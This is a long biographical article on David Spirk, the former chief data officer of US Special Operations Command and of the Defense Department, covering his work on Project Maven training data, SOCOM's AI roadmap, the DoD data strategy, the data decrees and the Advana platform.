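# The career of David Spirk, former chief data officer of the US Defense Department

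## Who is David Spirk, and how did he come to work on military data?

David Spirk is a former US Marine and intelligence official who now works as a senior counselor at Palantir, a data-software company. In July 2018 he became the first chief data officer of Special Operations Command (SOCOM), the headquarters in Tampa, Florida, that oversees all US special operations forces. In June 2020 he took the same job for the whole Defense Department. Michael Conlin had held that title since 2018, according to FedScoop's *Dave Spirk named DOD chief data officer*, although later biographies tend to call Spirk the department's first chief data officer. A Pentagon spokesperson described Spirk's post as the first to cover the department overall.

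A chief data officer (CDO) sets the rules for how an organisation collects, describes, shares and protects its data. *DOD's Chief Data Officer Aims to Deliver Data Reform* (Vergun, 2020), the department's announcement of Spirk's appointment, calls this "data governance" and defines it as a framework of rules and assigned roles that standardises how people handle data. Most of the work is dull, such as settling who owns a maintenance log, what its columns mean, which other offices may read it and in what format a contractor has to hand it over. In a department as large as Defense, the work is also very broad. Spirk told reporters in January 2022 that he could be discussing the price of milk in military shops one minute and talking to the chief of staff of the Air Force the next (Defense Writers Group, *David Spirk*, 2022).

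AI makes the dull questions matter more. Engineers teach a machine-learning system to recognise trucks by showing it training data, thousands of pictures in which a person has marked the trucks, rather than by writing rules. The training software adjusts the system until its answers match the marks. If the marks are wrong, the system learns the mistakes, and if every picture was taken from the same height on a clear day, it may fail in haze or from higher up. "Machine learning isn't magic," Spirk said in the same session. He went on to say that an organisation needs repeatable, testable flows of data to know when it can rely on a model and when the model has stopped performing.

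### From the Marines to Central Command

Almost everything on record about Spirk before 2018 comes from biographies that he or his employers supplied. The fullest is an official biography from about 2020, posted on an event page on the webinar platform BigMarker. It gives precise job titles but vague dates. The Defense Department's 2020 announcement confirms some of the posts, but the evidence for what he achieved in them is mostly his own account.

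Spirk served in Marine units on the US east coast and deployed to the Balkans, Africa and South Asia. After the September 2001 attacks, he went into Afghanistan with the 26th Marine Expeditionary Unit, a force of around 2,000 Marines and sailors that operates from Navy ships. The unit was then part of Task Force 58, the naval force that landed Marines in the south of the country. According to the biography, Spirk was among the Marines who captured the airfield at Kandahar and helped to reopen the US embassy in Kabul. Vergun writes that he was an intelligence specialist in Afghanistan.

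Military intelligence at Kandahar relied largely on office software. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a new history of military AI, describes how the Marine officer Drew Cukor worked during that operation. Excel tables listed al-Qaeda targets and PowerPoint diagrams showed who knew whom, but neither helped much. Cukor later ran Project Maven, for which Spirk would produce training data. Neither Kraus nor the biography describes the two men working together in 2001.

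The Marines next sent Spirk to Southern Command, which covers the Caribbean and Latin America south of Mexico. It is one of the 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations in a region or a function. He deployed to Colombia "numerous times" and held jobs in analysis and in targeting, which means using intelligence to identify people or places to act against. He then left the Marines with an honorable discharge.

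Spirk almost certainly left the Marines without retiring, although Inside Defense called him a "retired Marine" when he got the Pentagon job. Members of the US forces normally serve about 20 years before retiring with a pension, and the biography mentions a discharge rather than retirement. The department called him a "former Marine". Spirk has mentioned being a corporal, a junior enlisted rank. This fits a shorter stint but is weak evidence, since many career Marines also hold that rank early on.

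He stayed on at Southern Command as an Army civilian and set up the Venezuela division of its intelligence directorate. He also chaired a planning panel on "domain awareness", which roughly means knowing what is moving through a region by land, sea and air. In 2006 he joined the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. He was chief of operations there for the mission manager for Cuba and Venezuela, the official who coordinated the agencies' work on those two countries. According to the biography, he also led work on a strategy for giving US agencies and the Mexican government intelligence support against the drug cartels.

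Spirk returned to working on Afghanistan in 2008, when the Director of National Intelligence picked him to set up a new office for Afghanistan and Pakistan. He stayed on as its deputy and chief of operations. He ran the office day to day, kept the intelligence agencies' work on the two countries in line with their counter-terrorism work, and presented their senior view at the White House and to congressional leaders. eMerge Americas' *David Spirk*, a conference biography from 2026, also says he was in the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the civil service, during his intelligence career, but doesn't say when.

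In 2010 he moved to Central Command, the combatant command responsible for the Middle East and Afghanistan. Almost immediately, he went to Afghanistan as senior intelligence adviser to the commander of the International Security Assistance Force, the NATO-led coalition there. The biography also lists him as Central Command's deputy director of intelligence for operations. He oversaw four groups of staff, covering operations, plans, surveillance and reconnaissance, and sharing classified information with foreign partners. Central Command's drones were sending back far more video than anyone could watch, so the surveillance work put him close to the problem that Project Maven later addressed.

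A 2025 press release from PDW, a drone maker whose board he had just joined, places the deputy director's job at SOCOM instead. Central Command is more likely. Spirk's official biography lists the divisions he ran there but mentions only data and AI posts at SOCOM. He also told the Defense Writers Group that he had served at Central Command with Lt. Gen. Dennis Crall. The two headquarters share a base in Tampa and have similar abbreviations (USCENTCOM and USSOCOM), so a press officer could easily have swapped them. The same release describes him as advising the White House "during his military career", but according to the fuller account he was a civilian at the time.

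Sometime before 2017, he resigned from the Defense Intelligence Agency to go into business. He had been at Central Command, but the agency employs many of the civilians on the combatant commands' intelligence staffs, which probably explains why it was the agency he resigned from. The BigMarker biography doesn't name the business. It mentions a basketball training company that he founded and still ran in 2020, but calls it his "most recent" business, so he may have left for a different one.

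### The data refinery for Project Maven

The department recruited him back in early 2017 as associate director for technology investment in the Concept Development and Management Office, which belonged to the Secretary of the Air Force. According to the biography, his main task was to set up and lead the department's first "training quality data production refinery", whose customer was the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. The refinery turned raw video into examples from which a machine can learn.

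Maven began with a shortage of eyes. The Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War* cites an estimate that US drones sent back 327,000 hours of video in 2011, and another that Central Command alone might collect about 700,000 hours in 2017, some eighty years of viewing. On a visit to Baghdad in 2016 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, asked who was analysing the footage from the smaller drones. The answer was no one, according to Defense News' *DoD stands up team to take on PED intel problem* (2017). (PED stands for processing, exploitation and dissemination, the military's phrase for turning raw footage into something a commander can use.)

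That October the Pentagon's intelligence office formed a working group to look for an automated fix. After two months the group concluded that the fix would come from Silicon Valley's computer vision rather than from the defence laboratories. A modest demonstration helped win support for the idea. According to Kraus, a colleague of Cukor's paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. Deputy Secretary Robert Work liked it and asked for a formal proposal, which the group had ready by mid-February 2017.

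Work then signed the founding memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The memo is dated 26 April, so the Modern War Institute's date of 20 May for the team's creation is incorrect. Spirk's "early 2017" could therefore fall before Maven formally existed, and the biography does not make clear whether the department wanted him for Maven from the start. The team's first task in the memo, as quoted by Defense News, was to "organize a data-labeling effort" and develop or buy algorithms. The team was then to find computing power and fit the results into existing military systems in 90-day sprints.

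Turning video into training data starts with a list of things to find. Maven's first list had 38 classes of objects, chosen mostly for the fight against Islamic State, according to a July 2017 story from the Defense Department's news service. Someone then has to choose images for the training sets, and the analyst Gregory Allen (2017) reports that Maven's first sets took more than 150,000. Less than an hour and a half of continuous video at 30 frames a second would supply that many, but most would be nearly identical to the frames next to them, so a useful set has to draw on footage from across the archive. Allen writes that the images need to vary in altitude, viewing angle, resolution and how tightly the objects crowd together.

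Next, people label the images by hand, ordinarily by drawing a box around each object in a frame and picking its class from the list. Maven's people had to label each of those 150,000 images, and Allen reports that they hoped to reach a million by the end of January 2018. At an assumed one minute per image (not a figure from Maven), the first batch would take 2,500 hours, more than a year for one full-time person, and a million images would take over eight years. The labellers also need to know what a pickup looks like from a drone. A photograph published by Air Force Special Operations Command, in *New Artificial Intelligence technology assists Air Commandos with decision-making*, shows imagery analysts at a "data-tagging" training event in Florida in August 2017. The caption doesn't mention Maven, but the date and the task are consistent with it.

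Engineers use labelled images to train a model, and they normally hold some back to test it on images it wasn't trained on. Maven had to build its own clusters of graphics processors for this, because the department's existing cloud systems were unsuitable. The team trained early versions on partial data, gave them to analysts and passed the analysts' complaints back to the developers. Labelling, training and testing all ran at once, which is a large part of how six people with no background in AI got software into the field by December 2017 on a budget of about $70 million.

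Accounts differ on how well it worked. Allen, writing that same month, called the success "frankly incredible". Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated a news report of about 80 percent accuracy after a week of combat trials. The Modern War Institute puts early accuracy at around 50 percent. Kraus, summarising the new history, writes that the detections were wrong more than half the time and that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. These figures may not measure the same thing, since the share of a model's detections that are correct can differ a lot from the share of real objects it finds. The less favourable accounts still look more reliable, because they drew on years of hindsight and the testimony of users, whereas the 80 percent figure came out within weeks of the first deployment. Both poor labels and footage unlike anything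 in the training set can produce false detections, and none of these writers traces the errors to either.

The only source for Spirk's own part in Maven is one sentence in an official biography. It gives no figures for the refinery's staff or output, so it doesn't show how many of the 150,000 images he handled. Allen credits Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who directed the project, and Cukor, who led it, and does not mention Spirk. Vergun lists the Air Force job but does not mention Maven. The book that Kraus reviews, Katrina Manson's *Project Maven* (2026), is a full-length history that draws on more than 200 interviews. Neither the publisher's description nor Kraus's long review names Spirk. That is weak evidence, because a review leaves out most of the people in a book, but the claim about the refinery still rests on his own side's account.

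The claim is still plausible. Maven clearly needed such an operation, and the job title and year both fit. "First" is also reasonable if it means the first supply of training data for AI that troops would use in the field. Allen notes that the department had funded AI research for decades, but that Maven was its first attempt to put deep learning, the technique behind modern image recognition, into a combat theatre.

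Maven's first users were units of US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), whose commander, Gen. Tony Thomas, had told them to experiment relentlessly with the software. In July 2018 Thomas brought Spirk to Tampa as SOCOM's first chief data officer.

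## What did he do as the first chief data officer of Special Operations Command?

Gen. Tony Thomas had been pushing SOCOM towards AI for two years before he hired Spirk. In May 2016, as the command's new head, he told an industry conference that he wanted software to turn huge amounts of unstructured data into advice for every operator (the special forces term for their people in the field). His model was the film *Minority Report*, in which Tom Cruise sorts data with his hands, according to Government Executive's *The New Special Operations Commander Wants to Predict the Future* (2016).

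Around the same time, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, visited the Tampa headquarters with a Pentagon advisory board. Thomas recalled in a speech, covered by Trajectory's *USSOCOM Commander Seeks Real-Time Data Fusion* (2018), that Schmidt told him, "General, you are terrible at deep learning." Thomas said he nearly threw Schmidt out of the car, then decided he was right. SOCOM had more material than people could read. In fiscal year 2017 it collected 127 terabytes of data from captured documents, phones and drives, about 47 times the amount from the Osama bin Laden raid. Breaking Defense's *Fix It Before It Breaks* (2019) reports that Thomas later told a Senate committee Schmidt's visit had turned him into an AI "zealot".

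Spirk's exact start date is slightly unclear. His official biography says he joined in July 2018, but on 13 August Thomas told an intelligence conference in Omaha that SOCOM would establish the post of chief data officer on 20 August, according to C4ISRNET's *SOCOM to begin operating more in the open source* (2018). Most likely Spirk arrived in July and the post formally began in August. In a September 2019 interview, excerpted in i360Gov's *SOCOM leaders want to reduce the load on operators*, he marked one year in the job, which fits either date.

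Thomas made the new officer responsible for data governance, a "data first" culture and the spread of machine learning across the command. Spirk was also director of artificial intelligence for US special operations forces, and he reported directly to the commander. In a 2019 magazine article, *United States Special Operations Forces Artificial Intelligence Transformation*, Spirk wrote that Thomas arranged this to copy good practice in industry and to give the first projects the commander's backing.

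He needed that weight because other people controlled most of what he had to change. The aircraft, boats and people that generate SOCOM's data belong to four component commands, one each from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines. The acquisition executive buys the equipment and the chief information officer manages the networks, and Spirk was to work in "close partnership" with both. A data officer in that position can write rules, but he mostly has to persuade people to follow them, and it helps if they know the general listens to him.

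The arrangement was vulnerable to a change of commander, and Thomas handed over to Gen. Richard Clarke in March 2019, about eight months after Spirk arrived. Clarke stressed AI in his first remarks as commander, so the support survived the handover. The double job also outlasted Spirk. His successor, Thomas Kenney, lists both titles as his own in *SOCOM AI*, a set of briefing slides. Spirk told the Defense Writers Group in 2022 that he thought SOCOM had been the first combatant command with a chief data officer, and that Cyber Command quickly followed.

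### The AI strategy and the roadmap

Spirk's article is the best public account of SOCOM's first AI strategy. It names six areas where the command would start:

1. sensing what is going on and acting on it
2. moving forces around the battlefield
3. keeping communications working and defending networks from attack
4. training people and managing their careers
5. predictive maintenance, which means forecasting when equipment will need repair, and the planning of supplies
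6. dealing with suppliers, contracts and budgets

The last three of the six areas cover office work, namely hiring, spare parts and contracts. Any large company has to manage these, and they tend to come with years of records, so they are easier places to begin than combat.

Spirk wrote that SOCOM had already started projects in all six areas, and he described five. The headquarters was expanding its support for Project Maven. It was also testing whether software could pick out threatening messages for a new web operations centre in the part of the military that tries to influence foreign audiences. SOCOM and the Navy's special operations command were using virtual reality to begin producing data for future autonomous systems. A project with the Marines dealt with the fitness and welfare of troops and their families. The fifth project was predictive maintenance on the Army's special operations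 helicopters, which SOCOM hoped to extend to the Air Force's special operations fleet. None of the five is obviously about contracts or budgets, so his claim to have covered every area is slightly overstated.

Spirk said that SOCOM could not do this alone and needed four things from the wider department: Project Maven, the department's own chief data officer, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), and a planned department-wide cloud called the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI). The Pentagon had set up JAIC in 2018 to spread AI across the forces. JEDI was meant to let other units use a model built for one of them. According to Breaking Defense, the plan for the helicopter software was to finish the algorithm, upload it to JEDI and let any part of the military use it. The department cancelled the JEDI contract in July 2021, after a long dispute over the award.

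SOCOM could help Maven in return. An unnamed SOCOM source told Breaking Defense that much of Maven's success came from Thomas's willingness to let the team train its algorithms on special operations data and send the software to his most forward units. The source was praising their own boss, but the claim fits other accounts of Maven's first users.

Spirk turned to funding in May 2019, when he spoke at the Special Operations Forces Industry Conference in Tampa. He said SOCOM was about to start "the crafting of a real roadmap", which would help it decide what to spend on AI in its program objective memorandum for fiscal years 2022 to 2026, as DSIAC's *SOCOM to Develop New AI Strategy* (2019) reports. Each part of the department submits this five-year spending proposal well before the first year begins, so Spirk was planning for money that would not arrive before October 2021. Projects included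 in the memorandum have a good chance of steady funding, while the rest usually have to rely on whatever money is left over.

Spirk called the plan "three-six-five", for three lines of effort, six focus areas and five outcomes. The lines of effort were an AI-ready workforce, AI applications and outreach. All the component commands would meet in September to begin the work, without companies or universities, because Spirk wanted the military to settle its own requirements before hearing from outsiders. That order makes sense if the worry is that vendors will define the problem to suit their products, but the people writing the requirements may not know what the technology can do.

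At the same conference, he named Jeff Bezos's approach to building Amazon as one of his models. He took from it the idea of "freeing your data" through open application programming interfaces, according to Lee in *SOCOM Plans New Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. Such an interface is a published way for one program to request data from another. If a maintenance system has one, a planning tool can look up which helicopters are fit to fly. Without one, somebody has to export a spreadsheet or pay the contractor who built the system to connect it.

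SOCOM adopted a roadmap under Spirk's direction, according to the defence reporter Eversden, who covered his move to the Pentagon in June 2020. The reports don't show how much funding the roadmap received, and Spirk had left long before the first of those budget years began.

### The Data Engineering Lab

On 25 September 2019 Clarke opened the Data Engineering Lab, an unclassified laboratory in Tampa and the most tangible thing Spirk's office produced. The lab was inside SOFWERX, a building where SOCOM works with companies and inventors who don't normally deal with the military. It took seven months to complete and cost about $1.3 million, according to SOFWERX's *USSOCOM Data Engineering Laboratory Grand Opening* (2019). That is under 2 percent of the roughly $70 million that Maven had for its first effort.

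The lab's job was to build custom data tools for special operations units, evaluate data systems and help the command's data stewards keep their data sets in order. Data scientists, data architects and software developers would sit with people from the units, who knew what the data meant. Outside partners could also try their own software on SOCOM's data under controlled conditions, which is a better test than a sales demonstration, where the vendor picks the data. A SOCOM spokeswoman quoted in DSIAC's *SOCOM Ramps Up Efforts to Develop "Cutting-Edge Data Techniques"* (2019) said the lab's work also included robotic process automation, software that does repetitive clerical tasks such as copying figures between forms.

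More than 200 people from government attended the opening, and 50 companies showed their products. The lab and a group of Army operations research analysts had ten data projects under way by then, but SOFWERX doesn't name the projects or say what came of them. Because the lab is unclassified, it can let in start-ups whose staff have no security clearances, but it can't show them the secret material that makes up much of what special operations forces collect.

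Spirk spoke at the ceremony. His official biography says he "established and opened" the lab, while Eversden says he helped set it up. Eversden's account is probably more accurate, since SOFWERX supplied the building and Army analysts did some of the work.

### The Hyper-Enabled Operator

SOCOM spent five years on the Tactical Assault Light Operator Suit, a suit of powered armour, then replaced it with the Hyper-Enabled Operator, a concept that focuses on information instead of armour. *The Hyper-Enabled Operator*, by MacCalman, Grubb and colleagues, defines such an operator as a special operations professional whose technology increases situational awareness, reduces cognitive load and speeds up decisions "at the edge", meaning somewhere remote or hostile, far from headquarters and its computers.

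The theory behind it comes from the military strategist John Boyd, who described fighting as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. The side that completes the loop faster keeps changing the situation, so the other side is always reacting to an outdated one. MacCalman and colleagues want technology to make the first three steps take almost no time. Their examples include live translation, radios that pick up nearby digital signals and cameras that recognise objects and alert the operator. They add that SOCOM would have to test whether each one speeds up decisions, because more information can slow people down and a virtual screen that blocks the view of a doorway could get someone killed.

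The hard part is computing, because a soldier can carry only so much weight and battery power, which limits how powerful the devices at the edge can be. Powerful computers in a distant cloud can find more in the data, but sending it there takes time and needs a connection that an enemy may be jamming. The concept therefore depends on models that engineers train centrally and then compress to run on small devices. Training them takes well-organised, labelled data, and MacCalman and colleagues list a "data-centric culture" and a disciplined data management strategy among the foundations.

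In September 2019, Spirk argued that the Hyper-Enabled Operator could only exist if SOCOM reduced the operator's cognitive load "through automation and applied AI" (Rivers, 2019, *SOCOM Plans AI, Machine Learning Integration for Tactical Operations*). He also saw uses for machine learning in automating operations centres and in getting surveillance data to people in the field.

Spirk probably didn't originate the concept, though it is unclear how much he contributed to it. Eversden credits him with a "key role" in developing it but doesn't say what he did. MacCalman and colleagues set out the whole idea without naming him, and the director of SOCOM's Joint Acquisition Task Force claims in *Hyper-Enabled Operator* to have led the effort to define it. Spirk was responsible for the data it depended on and was one of the people who promoted it in public.

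### Engine data at the 160th Regiment

Spirk's most specific claim about results at SOCOM concerns the 160th Special Operations Aviation Regiment, known as the Night Stalkers, which flies special operations troops on their missions by helicopter. He told the Defense Writers Group in 2022 that "we found the ability to save $50 million" and improve readiness there by using live engine data to tell when parts needed changing, instead of flight hours that people typed into a disconnected system.

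Flight hours are a crude guide to wear. Two engines with the same hours can be in very different condition if one has flown in desert dust. A unit that replaces parts based on flight hours will throw away some good ones and miss some that are about to fail. Sensor readings show how each engine is performing, so mechanics can in principle replace the right part shortly before it breaks.

The regiment had started on this well before Spirk arrived. Jason Slusser, who was the maintenance technology officer at the Army's special operations aviation command, traces the work to 2011 in *The Power of Data Analytics in Aviation Sustainment*. That year, the 160th set up a data programme to find out what it costs to fly a helicopter. One early finding, which didn't require AI, was that most flights in the United States took place while the contract mechanics were at work. The aircraft were therefore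 away when the mechanics were free to fix them, so the regiment moved the mechanics' shifts.

The AI work began in 2018, when JAIC was looking for maintenance problems to solve. The 160th had data showing that one engine, the YT-706 in its MH-60M Black Hawks, was the fleet's biggest source of cost, maintenance work and disruption to missions. JAIC chose to start with "hot starts", in which the engine overheats during startup and the crew has to shut it down. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University then trained a model on readings from the helicopters' flight recorders to find combinations of temperature, pressure and speed that tended to come before trouble. The aim was to spot an engine that might fail within a few flight hours.

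The researchers had surprisingly few failures to learn from because the Night Stalkers look after their aircraft so well that nearly all the data showed healthy engines, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Machine Learning Identifies Precursors of Engine Failure* (2021). They partly compensated by building the physics of the engine into the model, so that it didn't have to learn everything from examples. The regiment's programmers packaged the result to run on a laptop, so a crew at a remote base can download the recorder's data and see the predictions without a good connection home.

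In the maintenance records, mechanics often logged a fault under a vague code or the wrong one. The 160th's own staff put data governance into practice by writing a tool that read the mechanic's written description, predicted which group of parts the fault belonged to and then predicted the specific code.

By the summer of 2020 the 160th was using the model to plan maintenance and to keep unhealthy engines off critical or remote missions, according to JAIC's *Mission Ready*. Slusser is more cautious and describes the regiment as still "working to operationalize" it.

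No independent source confirms Spirk's $50 million figure. Slusser, JAIC and Carnegie Mellon all describe the engine work, but none of them gives a savings figure for the regiment. The only sum in Carnegie Mellon's account is an estimate that a different programme, for the Air Force's F-16s, could save more than $100 million a year. Spirk didn't say whether his figure covered one year or many, or how it was calculated. "Found the ability to save" could also describe a forecast instead of money the regiment had already saved. He may not even have meant the hot-start model, since he talked about replacing parts on time and the model predicts only one kind of failure. Some savings are believable, given that this engine was the fleet's largest cost.

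The SOCOM source who praised Thomas to Breaking Defense said that the team at the 160th deserved the most credit because it took ownership of its data and prepared it for the algorithm. Spirk's article also treats the regiment's gains as already existing, and says SOCOM would help to mature them and spread them to other aircraft.

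## What did he do as chief data officer of the Defense Department?

The Defense Department announced Spirk's appointment on 19 June 2020, and he started three days later. His predecessor, Michael Conlin, came from the IT contractor DXC Technology and started on 30 July 2018, according to Nextgov's *The Pentagon Has Its First Chief Data Officer*. Biographies that call Spirk the department's first chief data officer are therefore wrong.

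Conlin's post as chief data officer (CDO) was under the chief management officer, who oversaw the department's business operations. The defence act for 2020 moved the post under the chief information officer (CIO), Dana Deasy, and gave the CDO access to all the department's data, including data from "warfighting missions". Federal News Network's *Pentagon racing to establish new chief data officer within CIO's office* describes a memo in which Deasy planned a new office of about ten people and hoped to have it running within 90 days. Spirk later told the Defense Writers Group that Deasy and the deputy secretary, David Norquist, had recruited him to shift the job towards joint warfighting. He was the first CDO to run the new office and the first to start the job with those legal powers.

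On paper, Spirk did not report directly to the deputy secretary, despite a later claim that he did. Vergun places the new office inside the CIO's organisation, and in May 2021 Norquist's successor, Kathleen Hicks, was still asking for a study of whether to separate the two. When the department reorganised in early 2022, a new official above Spirk was given the role of reporting directly to the deputy. The claim may come from Spirk's frequent dealings with both deputies, as he said that hardly a week passed without guidance from them.

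### The Data Strategy

The department published its DoD Data Strategy in October 2020, less than four months after Spirk arrived, and he probably inherited part of it. In July, Munoz described the strategy as "imminent" in *Pentagon moving out on data management initiatives, says CIO Deasy*. Deasy could already list its three areas of focus: joint operations, senior leaders' decisions and business analytics. He expected Spirk to follow up with an assessment and recommendations for carrying out the strategy. In a statement quoted by MeriTalk, Spirk said Deasy had told him to start with data for joint warfighting.

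The full strategy, which the department published with an *Executive Summary*, sets seven goals for data: it should be visible, accessible, understandable, linked, trustworthy, interoperable and secure (VAULTIS). Suppose an officer in Germany wants to know which Army helicopters could fly next week. The maintenance records are visible if the officer can find out that they exist, accessible if the officer can retrieve them, and understandable if someone has written down what each column means. Linked data uses the same identifier for a helicopter in the maintenance records and in the spare-parts system, so a program can join the two. Trustworthy data is complete and has a traceable origin. Interoperable data means the same thing in both systems, so "ready" can't mean fuelled in one and fully repaired in the other. Secure data is open only to people with permission to see it.

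One of the strategy's eight principles, on AI, says that "training-quality datasets" and the models built from them will increasingly become the department's most valuable digital assets, and makes the CDO responsible for managing them throughout their life. The wording closely resembles the "training quality data production refinery" in Spirk's official biography, so this part may well be his, though Norquist signed the foreword and no individual takes credit for the text.

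The strategy is weaker on how to reach its goals. It lists "All DoD data sources are catalogued" as one measure of progress on visibility, but sets no date for this or any other objective. The services and agencies were to write their own plans, with Spirk and a council of data officers overseeing them. Nextgov's *DOD Unveils First Enterprisewide Data Strategy* (2020) described the strategy as light on specifics. The strategy's one real threat was that systems that did not comply with data policy could lose funding or fail to get permission to operate.

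A broader strategy for data, analytics and AI replaced this one in November 2023, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Department of Defense's *DoD Data, Analytics, and AI Adoption Strategy* restates the seven goals, and in 2026 the Department of the Air Force's *DAF Data Strategy* still used them as its guiding principles. Officials evidently found the goals useful, but their continued use is little indication of how much of the data meets them.

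### The data decrees

Hicks turned the goals into orders. In a memo of 5 May 2021, the Department of Defense's *Creating Data Advantage* (2021), she issued five "data decrees":

1. Share data as widely as possible, because all of it belongs to the department as a whole.
2. List data sets in a shared catalogue, with instructions for connecting to them.
3. Let outside programs fetch the data automatically, through interfaces that follow open industry standards.
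4. Store data in a form that doesn't depend on particular hardware or software.
5. Follow the best practice in industry for controlling access to data and protecting it in storage, in transit and in use.

The third decree is the rule on open interfaces that Spirk had promoted at SOCOM, now signed by a deputy secretary. Spirk described the decrees as a chalk line, after which nobody should add more closed systems while the department gradually retired the old ones.

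The memo also strengthened Spirk's position by confirming his access to all the department's data and giving him a role in settling disputes when one office refused to share data with another. Offices that wanted to use a different analytics platform for senior leaders' decisions now needed approval from both Spirk and their own data officer. Spirk said his office had worked with Hicks on the memo, so he helped define these powers.

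Compliance was slow. The Defense Innovation Board (2024), a panel that advises the department, found that the decrees had "proven difficult to operationalize and scale" and blamed unfocused implementation. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the whole department to comply with them, in an AI strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), a name the Defense Department has also used since 2025. He gave the services and agencies 30 days to hand over the catalogues that Hicks had required almost five years earlier. Anyone who refused a data request from the central AI office had to justify the refusal within seven days. The memo suggests that Hegseth thought the decrees were worth keeping, but that most offices had not produced good catalogues.

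### Advana

Hicks's memo made Advana the single data platform for the secretary, the deputy secretary and their principal staff. Advana, short for "advancing analytics", copies data from hundreds of separate systems into one place and converts it to a common format. Breaking Defense traces the platform to 2019, when the comptroller's office wanted to reconcile incompatible databases so that the department could finally pass an audit.

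Spirk said that when he arrived, everybody assumed he would build a competitor to Advana or try to take it over. Instead, he left it with the comptroller's office and its director, Greg Little, and used it to collect other kinds of data, such as personnel and readiness records. This meant he didn't have to spend his first years building software with a tiny staff, but it also made him dependent on a system that accountants had designed for a narrower purpose.

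In January 2022 Spirk said Advana had 45,000 active users. That is plausible, because Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025) reports about 20,000 users within months of a 2021 launch and more than 72,000 by 2023. Some of the growth came because leaders had pushed commanders and offices "hard" to adopt the platform. But people also found it useful, and in 2022 it helped US troops and European partners track supplies for Ukraine.

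Spirk said senior leaders now used Advana to look at live data in their main meetings instead of PowerPoint slides. He also described an exercise in which officers combined Advana's readiness data with battlefield data and worked out responses in minutes, work that would typically have taken hours or days. He is the only source for both claims, and a later audit gives some reason to doubt how widely leaders adopted the practice of using live data.

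That audit, the Department of War Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026), covered the 387 systems that supply Advana with non-financial data. The auditors found no effective checks that the data arrived accurate and complete. Seventy-eight of the systems had no data-sharing agreement, which sets out who is responsible for what. The paperwork was inaccurate or incomplete for 26 of the 29 users with special privileges. Senior leaders' staff could give only limited examples of those leaders routinely using the non-financial data. The department rejected or did not fully address ten of the auditors' twelve recommendations.

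Spirk had left four years earlier and had never run Advana, so he was not responsible for most of this. But during his time in office, in November 2021, the Global Decision Support System, one of three systems the auditors examined closely, was connected to Advana, and it had no agreement until October 2024. Spirk had also anticipated the problem of unreliable data. *Official Explains DOD Data Strategy* (Vergun, 2021) reports that he and the finance office were designing a dashboard to grade data green, yellow or red for completeness and consistency. Five years later, the auditors found that the department still hadn't set up basic checks of that kind for its main platform.

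Advana's growth eventually overloaded it. Managers stopped development in June 2024 to strengthen the software, and in 2025 the office responsible for it lost nearly 60 percent of its workers, Defense One reports. Officials in that office said commands were starting to keep data to themselves again, while the department called claims of dysfunction "unfounded". In January 2026 Hegseth split the platform into three. One part, the War Data Platform, is meant to give AI agents and other software standard access to data, according to the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026). Extending Advana was still a reasonable choice in 2020, because any platform with 72,000 users would have needed rebuilding and a rival would have taken years to attract as many.

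### Data workers for the combatant commands

About a month after the decrees, Hicks approved the AI and Data Accelerator (ADA), which Spirk's office ran with JAIC, the department's AI centre. Each of the 11 combatant commands was to get five data workers (one civil servant and four contractors) who would stay there, for a total of 55. The commands would also get Advana and the data platform developed for Project Maven.

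Spirk's principal deputy, Clark Cully, did much of the early work. He travelled to the commands with people from JAIC and spent two days at each, asking staff which decisions they wanted to make and leaving the choice of software for later. This order is sensible because a command that starts with a tool tends to look for problems that fit it. Cully's team had visited eight of the 11 commands by January 2022.

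It was too early for results, since Spirk said then that the first teams had been in place for only about 60 days. His best example came from European Command, which was preparing for a possible crisis as Russia massed troops around Ukraine. Spirk said its acting data chief had told him that the new people and platforms allowed preparations that would otherwise have been impossible, but Spirk couldn't discuss the details. By the time he left in March, he was saying that European Command and Indo-Pacific Command were pleased with their experts. No outside evaluation of the teams from that period supports this.

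ADA was also supposed to help with joint all-domain command and control (JADC2), the plan to link sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. The Joint Staff led JADC2, and Spirk handled the data side. He and Lt. Gen. Dennis Crall, his former colleague at Central Command, held a data summit and signed joint directives that applied the decrees to the project. Spirk's office then used JADC2's draft plan to decide which data policies to write first. He cited a series of exercises under Gen. Glen VanHerck of Northern Command as evidence that commands could share one platform.

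Progress after that was poor. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025), which drew on interviews with officials from all 11 combatant commands, found that the department still had no framework for guiding investment in JADC2 or measuring its progress. The services and commands were building their own data systems largely in isolation, and analysts still did "swivel chair" work, reading from one screen and typing into another. Some obstacles were outside any data officer's control, such as staff classifying information too strictly to share it. But Spirk had called data the first line of effort in JADC2, and the decrees were meant to connect separate systems.

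### What he argued about data and China

Spirk's most consistent argument in office was that data quality matters more than quantity. By his account, he said so at a senior leaders' meeting in mid-2021, when the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked how much data the department had collected. For machine learning this is mostly right, since a training set gains little from more footage of the kind it already has. Quantity still matters for rare events, though. The engine model at the 160th Regiment had trouble because so few engines had failed.

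Spirk's remark that machine learning "isn't magic" refers partly to what happens after training. A model can work well until its inputs change, perhaps because a new camera replaces the old one or a maintenance system starts recording temperatures in different units. The model still runs and its answers look normal, so an office has to know where each input comes from and regularly compare the model's answers with known correct ones. If accuracy drops, good records help engineers work out whether the cause is a change in how the data is recorded or in real-world conditions. Spirk called data flows with these checks and records "testable, repeatable and trustable."

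He also wanted the department to put talent before tools. When a reporter asked which pitfalls the Army should avoid, he warned against chasing software while neglecting the people who would use it. In March 2021 he said talent and culture took up more of his time than the strategy's other three essential capabilities (architecture, standards and governance). ADA partly reflected this advice, since it sent people to the commands along with the platforms, but four in five of them were contractors rather than government employees.

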